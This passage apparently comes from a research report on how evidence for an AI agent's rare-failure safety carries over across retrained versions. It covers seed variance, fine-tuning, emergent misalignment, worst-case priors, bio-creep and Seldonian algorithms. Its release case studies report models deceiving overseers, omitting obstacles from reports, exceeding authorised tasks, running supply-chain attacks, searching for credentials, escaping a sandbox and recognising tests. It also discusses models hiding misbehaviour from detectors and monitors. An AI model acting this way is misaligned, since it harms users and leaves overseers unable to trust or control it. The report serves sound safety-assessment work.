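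Retesting old failures is not enough, though. Suppose the agent's developer collects 100 requests that reliably break version 1, and version 2 comes from a new pretraining run on the same data. If the agent behaves like these small models, about 39 of the requests will not reliably break version 2. The developer might mistake this for an improvement, although about 25 would have stopped working reliably if the developer had changed only the order of the safety examples. Other requests may now reliably break version 2, and the developer can find them only with new tests.

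### Further fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when the new data contains nothing harmful. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) studied how much the damage depends on the seed. They fine-tuned two small models on two general question-and-answer datasets, five times for each combination, and then gave the models 440 unsafe requests.

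In every combination, the fine-tuned models complied with substantially more unsafe requests than the original model did, but the size of the increase varied between seeds. In the most extreme case, two models trained with different seeds complied with 73% and 82% of the requests, a difference of about 40 requests. Some of this difference was due to randomness in the models' answers, because repeating the test on a single model also gave different scores.

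The content of the data seems to have been the main cause. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned one of the models on its own answers to the same questions, its compliance with unsafe requests rose far less. Running this experiment once would have shown a developer that fine-tuning on the original answers was harmful, but not exactly how harmful the next run would be.

*Emergent misalignment* is a more surprising effect of fine-tuning. As Fraser and colleagues recount, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model to write insecure code and found that it also became misaligned on unrelated questions. A developer writing a safety case therefore can't assume that training the agent for one new task has changed only its behaviour on that task.

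Fine-tuning a model on narrow data can make it misaligned on unrelated subjects, and this happens with many datasets. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models, one fine-tuned on medical data, one on finance data and one on sports data. On questions outside those subjects, 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of their answers, respectively, were misaligned. With only one model per dataset, these results don't show how much of the 7.7-point gap between the highest and lowest rates comes from the data and how much from chance.

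In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) found that models with similar overall rates of misaligned behaviour could misbehave in very different ways. They measured eight kinds of misaligned behaviour in eight models, using 13 fine-tuning datasets. A safety case for the agent has to count how often it destroys or leaks data, so an unchanged overall misalignment score after retraining isn't enough.

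There is some evidence that emergent misalignment is predictable rather than an accident of a few unlucky runs. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) tried different learning schedules for one narrow dataset, but found no run that learned the task equally well and stayed clearly better aligned on other tasks. Models' internal activations before fine-tuning also helped predict how well aligned their answers to particular questions would be afterwards.

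To measure how much behaviour varies between training runs, researchers would need to report each run separately. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) repeats its experiments with three seeds but reports only the average. An average of one failure per million tasks could come from three versions that each fail at that rate, or from two that never fail and one that fails three times per million. Customers would receive only one of these versions, so their failure rate could differ from the average.

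### What changed between releases

Releases of much larger models show how behaviour can change when developers alter several things. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, within days of releasing it. The update had made the model *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later partly blamed a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its usual pre-release tests had looked good, but none specifically measured sycophancy.

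In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, after internal tests showed more deception than in its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model didn't always accurately disclose what it had done and sometimes went beyond the tasks it was authorised to perform. According to Wall Street Journal reporting quoted in the newsletter thezvi, OpenAI hopes to train the same base model further for future releases. That suggests it thinks different training could correct the problem without a new base model.

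OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra performed much like the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. However, the new model was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. OpenAI also found that it had become easier to jailbreak, and then adjusted which high-risk requests the model refuses. A developer who had retested only a few kinds of behaviour could have missed the ones that got worse.

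In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that other people use, more often in simulations than earlier OpenAI models did. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the rates as 29.2% of runs for Astra, 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for the older GPT-5.5. Such comparisons can depend heavily on the test, and AISI had switched off the filters that normally block this behaviour.

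Other tests point the other way:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| AISI: completed a supply-chain attack in simulation | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| OpenAI: went beyond its permitted targets on hard or impossible tasks | 48% | 0% |
| Apollo Research: falsified data labels in a simulated research task | 36% (36 of 100) | 0.17% (17 of 10,000) |
| OpenAI: serious misbehaviour in simulated coding work | 0.135% (73 of 54,218) | 0.063% (34 of 54,218) |

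The second row comes from OpenAI's launch announcement and the last two from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). For the last row, OpenAI had both models continue past coding tasks from its own staff with simulated tools, and a monitor flagged misbehaviour such as deleting cloud data without approval. Astra received fewer serious flags overall but more flags for searching for access credentials, so whether it was safer depends on the behaviour being measured.

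The wording of the instructions can affect the rate of misbehaviour more than the model version does. In an earlier count in the system card, AISI found that Astra misbehaved in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't say whether internet access was allowed, but in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. That is a 30-fold difference, while the rates for Astra and Sol in AISI's later comparison differ by less than a factor of five.

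Evaluation awareness makes all these comparisons less certain. Astra's reasoning showed signs of it in 9.6% of OpenAI's simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI counted only tasks where neither model showed such signs, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Apollo Research found awareness in over 40% of Astra's samples and didn't consider the low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence about the model's alignment. Apollo also tested a near-final version, so applying its result to the released model requires an argument that the last changes made little difference.

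Capabilities can change just as abruptly. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* describes AISI's hardest simulated attack on a company network. GPT-6.2 Astra completed it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its uninterrupted runs, while Sol never did. A set-up error had given the Astra models more initial access than AISI intended. The two Astra versions behaved alike, but an inability argument based on Sol's failure would have been false for both.

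These comparisons don't show why the behaviour changed. OpenAI says its alignment improvements in Astra ranged from the composition of the pretraining data to the grading during later training, but it compared one finished model with another. If it trained Sol and Astra again from the same recipes, the differences might be larger or smaller. This matters for predicting how the next version will behave, though not to a customer using the released one.

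### How much rare failures vary

All of this evidence concerns failures common enough to count. The rarest in the comparisons above are the serious flags in OpenAI's simulated coding work, at about 630 per million tasks for Astra, while the agent's limit is one per million. In the study by Chang and colleagues, each model gave about 64,000 answers, so even if a model had refused every time, the zero-failure bound would have been about 47 failures per million.

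The rate of rare failures can vary between training runs even when the average rate of common failures is stable. Suppose the agent's serious failures can come only from five unusual kinds of task, each making up one in a million tasks, and each training run has a 20% chance of producing a version that always fails on a given kind, independently of the others. The average rate of serious failures over many versions is one per million tasks. But about 33% of versions would never fail seriously, 41% would fail once per million tasks, and 26% would fail at least twice per million and so exceed the limit.

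If the failures came instead from 5,000 kinds of task, each a thousand times rarer, random differences between versions would mostly cancel out, and nearly every version would be within a few per cent of the average. An average over thousands of requests is closer to this second case. Nobody knows which case better describes one-in-a-million failures in a large model. The answer affects how much of the evidence from earlier versions applies to a new one, and whether a developer can make claims about the training procedure itself.

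Measuring the spread directly would be expensive. Suppose the developer trains ten versions of the agent in the same way and runs each on ten million test tasks, expecting about ten serious failures per version. The tests would cost $10 million at ten cents per task, and $20 billion at $200 per task. Even if all ten versions had the same true failure rate, chance would typically make their counts differ from the average by about a third, so the experiment could reveal only large differences between versions.

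The developer would also have to pay for ten training runs. Chang and colleagues cite an experiment that pretrained ten models with seven billion parameters each. Each model took about 15,000 GPU-hours. The largest models cost far more to train, and their developers rarely publish repeated runs.

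## How much of the old version's evidence can a new version inherit?

On the strictest view, a new version inherits none of the old version's evidence. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires the tests behind a reliability claim to use the same version of the software. The usual statistical methods also require this, because they estimate a single fixed failure rate, which retraining may change. The agent's developer would then need 3 million failure-free tests for every release.

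The strict view is logically right. Even if the old version completed a billion tasks without failure, the new one could fail on every task. To use the old tests as evidence about the new version, an assessor needs a further premise that connects the two. The obvious candidate is that retraining hasn't made the agent worse.

### What a belief in improvement is worth

Suppose an assessor has confidence *c* that the old version meets its target and confidence *φ* that the new version is no worse. If both beliefs are true, the new version meets the target too. The chance that at least one of them is false can't exceed (1 − *c*) + (1 − *φ*), so

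confidence in the new version ≥ 1 − (1 − *c*) − (1 − *φ*) = *c* + *φ* − 1.

If *c* is 99% and *φ* is 95%, the assessor can be at least 94% confident in the new version before testing it, regardless of how the two doubts are related.

Each further retraining lowers the guarantee by 5 percentage points, so after five retrainings it is down to 74%. It would be 77% if all the doubts were independent, so the worst-case assumption about how they combine accounts for only about 3 points of the loss. With a release every three months, the guarantee reaches zero after five years. To remain 95% confident after five retrainings, the assessor would have to be 99.2% sure each time that the new version was no worse.

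New tests can restore the confidence. If *c* refers to the engineering goal of one failure in ten million tasks, which is stricter than the target, the assessor can use the 94% as the starting point for conservative Bayesian inference, the worst-case method described earlier. The developer then needs about 210,000 clean tests instead of 3 million for 95% confidence that the new version meets its target, and 2.0 million instead of 4.6 million for 99% confidence. After five retrainings with no tests in between, it needs 2.1 million for 95% confidence and 3.9 million for 99%.

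The formula is easy to misapply because both *c* and *φ* must describe what the assessor believes after seeing the old version's record, and the record affects both. A long run without failures makes it more likely that the old version is very good, but a very good version is harder for the new one to match.

### The worst case for a replacement system

In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) work out what an assessor can claim about a new system from two beliefs. The assessor has confidence *c* that the old system fails with probability at most *p*, and confidence *φ* that the new one is no worse. The researchers assume that both systems have the same requirements and environment. One of their examples is a new emergency shutdown system for a nuclear reactor. They find the joint prior that gives the new system the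 highest expected probability of failure while still fitting both beliefs.

Before any tests of the new system, that worst case is

1 − (*c* + *φ* − 1)(1 − *p*).

Under the worst prior, the new system has a probability of only *c* + *φ* − 1 of being as good as *p*, and otherwise it fails every time. If the assessor is 99% confident that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 demands and 90% confident that the new one is no worse, the new system could have an 11% chance of failing on its first demand.

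A few tests remove most of this pessimism. The worst case falls to 0.51% after 10 clean tests and 0.104% after 1,000. It never falls below 0.1%, because clean tests can't rule out that the old system fails exactly once in 1,000 demands and the new one is equally good.

An assessor can get below that floor only by making a stronger claim about the old system. If the assessor is also 50% confident that the old system has no faults, 10,000 clean tests bring the worst case to 0.0037%. Hardly anyone could defend that belief about a large neural network. A detailed distribution of the old version's possible failure rates also lowers the floor, but doesn't remove it unless the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse.

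As with other priors, a weak belief can require more tests than no belief at all. In one of their examples, an assessor who is 90% confident in the improvement needs 100,000 clean tests to support a claim that takes about 40,000 by the classical method. In another, an assessor who is certain of the improvement needs 100,000 tests instead of 175,000.

Littlewood and colleagues also warn against reusing the old version's distribution of failure rates as the prior for the new one, which can look cautious when the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse. Suppose the old agent is equally likely to fail 0.1 or 10 times per million tasks. With the same prior, 300,000 tests without a failure bring the new version's expected failure rate down to 0.58 per million. But if the old rate was 10, retraining might have reduced it to 4.5. The remaining failures would then be harder to detect,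 and the expected rate after the same tests would be 1.03 per million, just above the limit.

The hardest part is choosing *φ*. Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case where anyone had assigned it a value. They suggest that a programmer who fixes a bug is more likely to improve a program than to damage it, so *φ* should be above 50%, and that adding safety checks justifies a higher value. Retraining is harder to judge because nobody can list exactly what it changed.

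### When a good record counts against the next version

Zhao and colleagues asked a slightly different question about self-driving cars, namely how confident an assessor can be that a new version meets its target. Let *θ* be the confidence, before testing, that the old version meets the engineering goal *ε*. The old version completes *n*₁ tasks without a failure and the new one completes *n*₂. In the worst case, there are three possibilities:

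- Both versions are at the engineering goal. This has weight *G* = (*θ* + *φ* − 1)(1 − *ε*)^(*n*₁ + *n*₂).
- Both versions just miss the target *p*. This has weight *M* = (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)^(*n*₁ + *n*₂).
- The old version is almost perfect and the new one just misses the target. This has weight *D* = (1 − *φ*)(1 − *p*)^*n*₂, if the old version's failure rate is close enough to zero to ignore.

The assessor's confidence is *G*/(*G* + *M* + *D*), provided that *θ* + *φ* is above 1.

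In one example, the old version of a self-driving car has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to show with 95% confidence that it is as safe as a human driver. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99% certain, it needs about 19 million miles. At 80% certainty, it needs about 170 million, more than twice as many as the old version.

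In the same calculation for the agent, old evidence first helps and then hurts. The table assumes that *θ* is 90%, *φ* is 95%, and the developer wants 95% confidence in the new version.

| Clean tasks by the old version | Clean tests needed for the new version |
|---|---|
| None | 1.3 million |
| 3 million | 0.6 million |
| 30 million | 3.5 million |
| 90 million | 10 million |

Ninety million tasks are three months of normal use. An agent at the engineering goal would fail about nine times in that period, so a record with no failures suggests that the old version was much better than the goal. The record therefore raises the probability of *D*, in which the old version was almost perfect and the new one is worse. The assessor started with 95% confidence that the new version was no worse than the old one, but after 90 million tasks without a failure, that confidence falls to 0.2% in the worst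 case.

Something similar happens even without pessimistic mathematics. Suppose every version comes from the same training procedure, versions differ only by chance, and no two are equally good. If the current version is the best of ten, the next one has only a one in eleven chance of being better. A developer who retrains an unusually good version should expect to lose some of its quality.

Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, found a condition under which a good record for the old version never lowers confidence in the new one. The assessor must have confidence *φ* that the new version is no worse, whatever the old version's failure rate. As the old version's failure-free record grows, worst-case confidence in the new version then approaches *φ*, even with no new tests. For the agent, a *φ* of 95% would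 give nearly 95% confidence before any new tests, and 99% after about 1.8 million failure-free tests.

Their example is a car whose maker adds an independent safety monitor. The new system then fails only in cases where the old one would also have failed, so the change can do harm only through a design error. Retraining doesn't meet this condition. In the jailbreak experiments described in the previous section, some requests reliably broke one model but not its retrained counterpart, and the reverse also happened. The condition would hold if a developer left the weights unchanged and added a permission check.

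A record of past retrainings could provide some evidence for *φ*. But to show with 95% confidence that *φ* is at least 95%, the developer would need 59 retrainings in a row that did not make the agent worse, which would take almost 15 years of quarterly releases. Even that record would cover typical versions and might not apply to the successor of an unusually good one.

Old evidence also loses much of its value when only the environment changes. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer conditions. They assume 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter. In their example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones, and more winter driving would add little. They leave software changes for future work.

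### Small losses that add up

A developer could also run a *non-inferiority test*, a statistical test of whether the new version is no worse than the old one by more than a fixed margin. Drug makers use such tests to compare new treatments with existing ones.

For rare failures, this comparison takes more testing than a direct check against the target. Suppose the developer allows the failure rate to rise by 20%, accepts a 5% chance of approving a version whose rate has risen that much, and wants an 80% chance of approving one that is just as good as the old. The developer then needs to observe about 370 failures from each version, which takes about 370 million tasks per version at one failure per million. If the developer allowed the failure rate to double, each version would still need about 26 million tasks. Better agents take longer to compare because they fail less often. In practice,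 developers will compare more common outcomes, such as how often the agent completes a task, which reveal little about its rare failures.

A non-inferiority test allows each new version to be slightly worse than the one before. If every release fails 20% more often than the last, the failure rate about doubles in a year of quarterly releases and is about six times as high after ten releases, even if every individual comparison is correct. Medical statisticians call this gradual decline *bio-creep*.

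Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated how it could happen to diagnostic software. They measured *sensitivity*, the share of sick patients the software identifies, and *specificity*, the share of healthy patients it clears. A new version was acceptable if it was at most five percentage points worse on either measure and better on at least one. Feng and colleagues compared six policies for approving updates automatically, including two they designed to limit bad approvals (BAC and BABR).

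The table gives the average sensitivity of the final approved version in three of their simulations. In the first, each proposed version loses a little on one measure and gains half that amount on the other, and the measure that declines alternates. In the second, versions improve at first and then alternate between periods of decline and improvement. In the third, the developer retrains the software on a growing set of patient data.

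| Policy | Which updates it approves | Gradual decline | Ups and downs | More data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | None | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| Blind | All | Becomes useless | 71.1% | 95.8% |
| Baseline | Acceptable compared with the first version | 77.9% | 74.9% | 95.8% |
| Reset | Acceptable compared with the last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 95.6% |
| BAC | Acceptable compared with every approved version, within a limited error budget | 77.8% | 79.9% | 95.2% |
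| BABR | As BAC, but proven improvements earn more error budget | 77.7% | 79.9% | 95.4% |

Reset lost seven points of sensitivity in the first simulation because its standard fell with every approval. Baseline avoided this but did badly in the second simulation, where the first version was so weak that later versions could lose most of their gains and still pass. BAC and BABR did well in both because they required each new version to be acceptable compared with all its approved predecessors. The last column shows what is lost by refusing all updates.

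A developer who proposes enough bad versions will eventually get one approved by luck. BAC's error budget therefore limits the total chance of error across all tests in a moving window of time.

These protections have limits. When Feng and colleagues made the relative quality of versions change over time, BAC ended with a sensitivity of 63%, compared with 77% for the original version. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that such policies control errors only if the data distribution stays the same. Feng and colleagues also acknowledge BAC and BABR can't limit errors indefinitely without greatly reducing the average performance of the approved versions over time. They suggest that experts do a full review every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

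The agent's safety case has one advantage over Reset, because its limit of one failure per million tasks stays the same when the developer approves a new version. But the medical software made mistakes on about a fifth of patients, so a few hundred new cases at a time were enough to compare versions. The agent's serious failures are too rare to compare versions with so few cases.

### What the developer has to redo

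The different kinds of evidence in a safety case depend on the weights to different degrees.

| Evidence | What the developer can keep | What the developer must redo |
|---|---|---|
| Test counts | The tasks, the test environments and the grading software | All the runs, and the grader's detection rate |
| Priors | The record of earlier versions | The argument that this record applies to the new training run |
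| Rare-event estimates | The list of dangerous task types | The failure counts, the fitted tails and anything calculated from the model's internals |
| Capability margins | The dangerous score and the required margin | The new version's score, including attempts to bring out its full ability |
| Barriers outside the model | Proofs about unchanged permissions, and tests of the backups | The rate at which filters and monitors miss the new version's attempts |

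Reusing test tasks saves the work of building new ones, but the reused tasks are valid evidence only if the new version hasn't learned from them. A developer who trains version 2 on the tasks that version 1 failed can't count those tasks as fresh evidence. Drawing new tasks from recent use avoids this problem and also reveals changes in the operating profile. A more capable version may itself cause such changes, because customers will give it harder tasks.

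Some rare-event methods can reuse information from the old version more safely than others. In the method that Berkeley and DNV developed, the tester predicts where failures lie but always draws a fixed share of the tests from normal operation. The prediction can come from the old version. If the failures have moved, the bound becomes looser but remains valid, as long as the developer runs the tests on the new version. If a bound instead relies on a line fitted to the old version's riskiest requests, it may no longer be valid when the tail changes, and the developer can't detect the change from the fit.

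Capability margins can shrink without anyone breaking a rule. In the earlier example, a version that scored 5% was safe unless later improvements multiplied its score by eight. If retraining raises the score to 10%, the new version still passes, but a fourfold improvement would make it dangerous.

Evidence about barriers outside the model carries over best. The proof that the agent can't delete or send customer data during routine tasks holds whatever the weights are, so the developer has to repeat only the 30,000 administrator tests for each release.

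Even this argument assumes that the new version can't get around the software. OpenAI's long-running model found a weakness in its sandbox in circumstances where earlier models had usually given up. A monitor's miss rate is even more likely to change between versions, because it depends on what the model tries. If human testers attacked the monitor more skilfully than any current model could, their result may hold for several versions, but the developer has to check at each release that the new model hasn't overtaken them.

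### What regulators accept

Regulators accepted comparisons with an existing system long before AI. Littlewood and colleagues mention French railway law, which requires a changed system to be at least as safe as before, and a simplified American procedure for medical devices that are "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. They found that nobody had worked out formally what such claims imply about reliability.

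The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) started close to the strict view for medical AI, approving only "locked" algorithms and requiring a separate review for later updates. In 2019 it proposed letting companies describe in advance their planned changes and their method of checking them. Feng and colleagues pointed out that the proposal didn't specify how such a method should work.

Congress gave the idea a legal basis in 2022, under the name *predetermined change control plan*. In the plan, a manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. This suits an algorithm that its maker retrains on more data of the same kind. A useful plan would be much harder to write for a general-purpose agent whose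 next version has a new base model and new abilities.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI compares the finished models instead. It reduces some of a developer's duties, such as using outside evaluators, if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model for a particular risk. This requires that the developer foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm, that the new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error, and that no known difference between the models is likely to increase the risk.

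This makes sense for harms that require skill, because a model that scores no higher on tests of dangerous skills is probably no more useful to an attacker. Similar test scores are weaker evidence about how a model is inclined to behave. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was easier to jailbreak before OpenAI adjusted it. A short benchmark also can't detect a change in failures that happen once per million tasks.

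Whether small losses can add up depends on the reference model. If developers keep comparing new models with the same fully assessed reference, the provision works like Feng and colleagues' Baseline policy. If a model that qualified by comparison could become the next reference, the provision would work more like their Reset policy.

### Adding up miles from different releases

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, publishes studies that compare its cars' crash rates with those of human drivers. These studies combine miles from long periods in which Waymo repeatedly updated its software. The totals measure the service's average safety, weighted by the miles each release drove, but don't show how safe the latest release is.

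Suppose three earlier versions of the agent each completed 90 million tasks and failed 0.2 times per million, for a total of 54 failures. A fourth version then fails five times per million, which gives 35 failures in the 7 million tasks of its first week. The combined rate for all four versions is 89 failures in 277 million tasks, or 0.32 per million. That is well below the limit of one per million, even though the version customers are now using fails at five times the limit.

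Without pooling evidence across versions, though, a developer may never have enough about any one release. In the RAND calculation, a fleet of 100 cars would need 12.5 years to show that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. With a new release every three months, the fleet would go through 50 versions in that time.

Zhao and colleagues describe one argument for treating the failure rate as constant across updates. If a separate safety system that doesn't use machine learning prevents most accidents, a car's overall safety may stay roughly the same while the learning part changes. They call this a first approximation and say that thoroughly retraining a component could alter the failure rate. The argument therefore suits minor updates better than a new base model.

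A developer that pools evidence across releases should also publish the number of failures and the amount of use for each release. If the latest release accounts for 1% of the use in a record with no failures, the upper bound on its failure rate from its own use alone is 100 times as high as the bound from the whole record.

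## Can the training procedure be certified instead of each model?

If a developer could show that its training procedure reliably produces safe models, it wouldn't have to make the safety argument from scratch for every new version. Pooling evidence across releases would also be easier to justify, because each release would be another sample from the same procedure.

Such a claim needs two rates. For the agent, it might be that at least 95% of training runs produce a version that fails at most once per million tasks. Testing a version on tasks can support the one-in-a-million failure rate, but supporting the 95% requires counting how many training runs produce a version that meets that rate.

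### Counting training runs

Call a run bad if its version exceeds the agent's limit. The zero-failure bound then works for runs as it does for tasks:

| Training runs, all good | Share of runs that could still be bad (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 48,000 | 1 in 16,000 |

The last row is the limit on catastrophic versions from the first section.

A company that does its largest training run only once has a sample of one. If the resulting version is good, the company can rule out only that more than 95% of such runs are bad. Testing that version further doesn't enlarge the sample.

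The developer also has to find out whether each run was good. Testing 59 versions on 3 million tasks each would cost about $18 million at ten cents per task and $35 billion at $200. Good versions can still fail these tests. Even if each version failed an average of only once per ten million tasks, the chance that all 59 would finish testing without a failure would be about one in 50 million, so the developer would need longer tests that allow a few failures.

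Repeating only the last stages of training takes much less compute. But if all 59 runs start from the same base model, they sample fine-tuning 59 times and pretraining only once. In the jailbreak experiments by Chang and colleagues, models that shared a base model had nearly the same weak points, so those runs could miss most of the variation. Retraining small models also takes little compute, but the developer would then have to argue that large models fail as often as small ones.

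The procedure also has to stay the same while the developer counts, which it rarely does from one release to the next.

A small sample of training runs is more useful for finding common defects. If a defect appears in half of all runs, the chance that none of ten runs has it is about one in 1,000.

### Retraining until a version passes

A developer could accept that some runs are bad and retrain until a version passes its test. Suppose a share *r* of runs is bad, bad versions pass with probability *β* and good ones pass with probability *γ*. The probability that the released version is bad is then

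*rβ* / [*rβ* + (1 − *r*)*γ*].

The table uses a *γ* of 95%:

| Share of bad runs (*r*) | Released version is bad if *β* = 5% | If *β* = 50% | If *β* = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.3% | 12% | 20% |
| 90% | 32% | 83% | 90% |

With a *β* of 5%, a version that passes the same test is fairly safe to release if most runs are good, but has a one in three chance of being bad if most runs are bad. The agent's test of 3 million tasks does slightly worse. If bad versions fail right at the limit and good ones fail once per ten million tasks, a version that passes has a 1.7% chance of being bad when most runs are good and a 38% chance when most are bad.

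The number of failed attempts matters because nobody knows *r*, and each rejection is evidence that it is high. If the developer knew *r*, a version that passed on the seventh attempt would be as trustworthy as one that passed on the first. Suppose the developer is initially 99% sure that *r* is 20% and thinks there is a 1% chance that it is 90%. If six versions fail and the seventh passes, the chance that *r* is 90% rises to 83%, and the chance that the released version is bad is about 27%.

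Limiting the number of attempts gives some protection. With *β* at 5% and at most three attempts, the developer would release a version 99% of the time if *r* is 20%, but 36% if *r* is 90%.

Using the test during training is more dangerous, because it raises *β*. Training adjusts the weights in whatever way improves the score, and hiding bad behaviour from the test may take a smaller adjustment than removing it. The Alignment Forum post *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* gives an example in which 90% of training methods produce a misaligned model, one whose aims conflict with its developer's. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If the developer retrains until a model passes, that model has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the developer trains against the test, the chance falls to about 10% by the post's estimate, the same as with no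 test.

The 50% follows from the formula, but the 10% depends on the assumption that every misaligned model that fails the test is very similar to a misaligned one that passes. A commenter on the post objects that training on a test may also make more models aligned. A reply to the post, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that some measures of alignment are better used in training and others are better held back from it.

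If training on the test made bad versions as likely to pass as good ones, the test would no longer filter anything out, and according to the formula the chance of a bad release would equal *r*. To do as well as a held-back test with a *β* of 5%, training on the test would then have to reduce *r* from 20% to 1.3%, or from 90% to 32%. It would still save money by requiring fewer runs. The temptation is greatest when most runs are bad, because a developer using the held-back test needs about seven runs on average if *r* is 90%, compared with 1.3 if *r* is 20%.

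Information about the test can also leak into training through people. If staff use the failed tests to choose the next training data, *β* rises even though the model was never trained directly on the test. According to the post, this can happen but is a much smaller problem in practice than direct training. A second test that nobody has used for such decisions would help. If two independent tests each had a *β* of 5% and a *γ* of 95%, requiring a model to pass both instead of one would cut the chance that a released model is bad from 32% to 2.4% at an *r* of 90%.

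### Algorithms that can return no model

Some training algorithms have a held-back test built in. *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019) calls them *Seldonian*, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. The user chooses a measure *g* of undesirable behaviour, which is above zero if a model is unacceptable, and an accepted chance of error *δ*. If *a*(*D*) is what the algorithm returns after training on data *D*, it must satisfy

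P(*g*(*a*(*D*)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − *δ*.

The algorithms usually work in three steps:

1. Split the data into two parts.
2. Use the first part to train a candidate model that performs well and seems likely to pass the test.
3. Use the second part to calculate an upper bound on *g* with confidence 1 − *δ*. Return the candidate if the bound is zero or lower, and otherwise return "No Solution Found".

Returning no model counts as acceptable because the user can often keep the existing system. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) points out that an algorithm that never returns a model would satisfy the condition, so the designer must also aim for an algorithm that returns useful models.

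The probability in the condition describes training, because a finished model is either acceptable or not. If someone collected many datasets in the same way and trained on each, at most about a share *δ* of the runs would produce an unacceptable model. This bound follows from a proof, whereas this kind of claim would otherwise take 59 runs to support.

Thomas and colleagues tested the approach on data from 43,303 Brazilian students. Standard algorithms that predicted university grades from entrance exams overestimated men's grades on average and underestimated women's. The Seldonian versions kept the average errors for men and women within 0.05 grade points of each other, with about 95% probability.

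In a second experiment, a Seldonian algorithm adjusted insulin doses for a simulated person with diabetes. It could replace the existing treatment only if the data gave enough confidence that low blood sugar would not become more common. In 200 trials it never made low blood sugar more common, while a standard algorithm often did, despite being penalised for low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm needed one to five months of data before it could improve the treatment. A simulator makes 200 training runs practical, and 200 runs with no bad results bound the share of bad runs at about 1.5%.

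For the agent, *g* would be the failure rate minus one in a million. The third step would then require 3 million tests without a failure for every version, so the guarantee doesn't reduce the amount of testing. The guarantee covers the procedure only because the procedure includes a test of each model.

The choice of statistical method also matters when failures are rare. The strict algorithms use Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a known range but would require about 1.5 trillion clean tests of the agent. Less strict algorithms use Student's t-test, which assumes that averages follow a bell curve. If no test fails, the measured spread is zero, so the upper bound on the failure rate is also zero, and the agent would pass after two clean tests. The developer should instead use the exact calculation behind the zero-failure bound.

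*δ* limits the probability that a run returns a bad model, but the share of returned models that are bad can be much higher. Suppose 90% of candidates are bad and 5% of those pass. Only 4.5% of runs return a bad model, which satisfies the guarantee for a *δ* of 5%, but 32% of the returned models are bad. If a developer responds to "No Solution Found" by retraining until a model passes, the guarantee for a single run no longer covers the result.

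Thomas and colleagues say their framework doesn't address undesirable behaviour that the user never considered. The basic guarantee also assumes that the data resemble real use. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes extensions for conditions that change over time and for populations that differ between training and deployment. It also says that a Seldonian algorithm cannot regulate a model that someone else has already trained, which matters to companies that build agents on other companies' models.

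More recent work states the guarantee in a form closer to a safety case. *SMC-ES* (2026) returns a control policy and guarantees, with confidence 1 − *δ*, that the probability of a scenario in which the policy breaks a safety rule or performs below a stated level is at most *ε*.

### A guarantee for language models

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, applied the Seldonian approach to language models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. They trained a *cost model* to score how harmful an answer is, using people's judgements of which of two answers was more harmful. They then trained the language model to be helpful while keeping the average harm score of its answers low, and tested on held-back prompts whether that average was below a threshold.

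In 30 trials with a *δ* of 10%, the algorithm never returned a model that exceeded the threshold. If the trials were independent, this would bound the share of runs that return such a model at 9.5%, just below the 10% that the guarantee allows. But each trial resampled the same data, so the trials probably weren't fully independent. All 30 candidates passed the safety test, so the experiment doesn't show how well the test rejects bad candidates.

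Chittepu and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one that has no final test, using five thresholds and one training run for each. Their method met all five thresholds, but the earlier one exceeded the two strictest.

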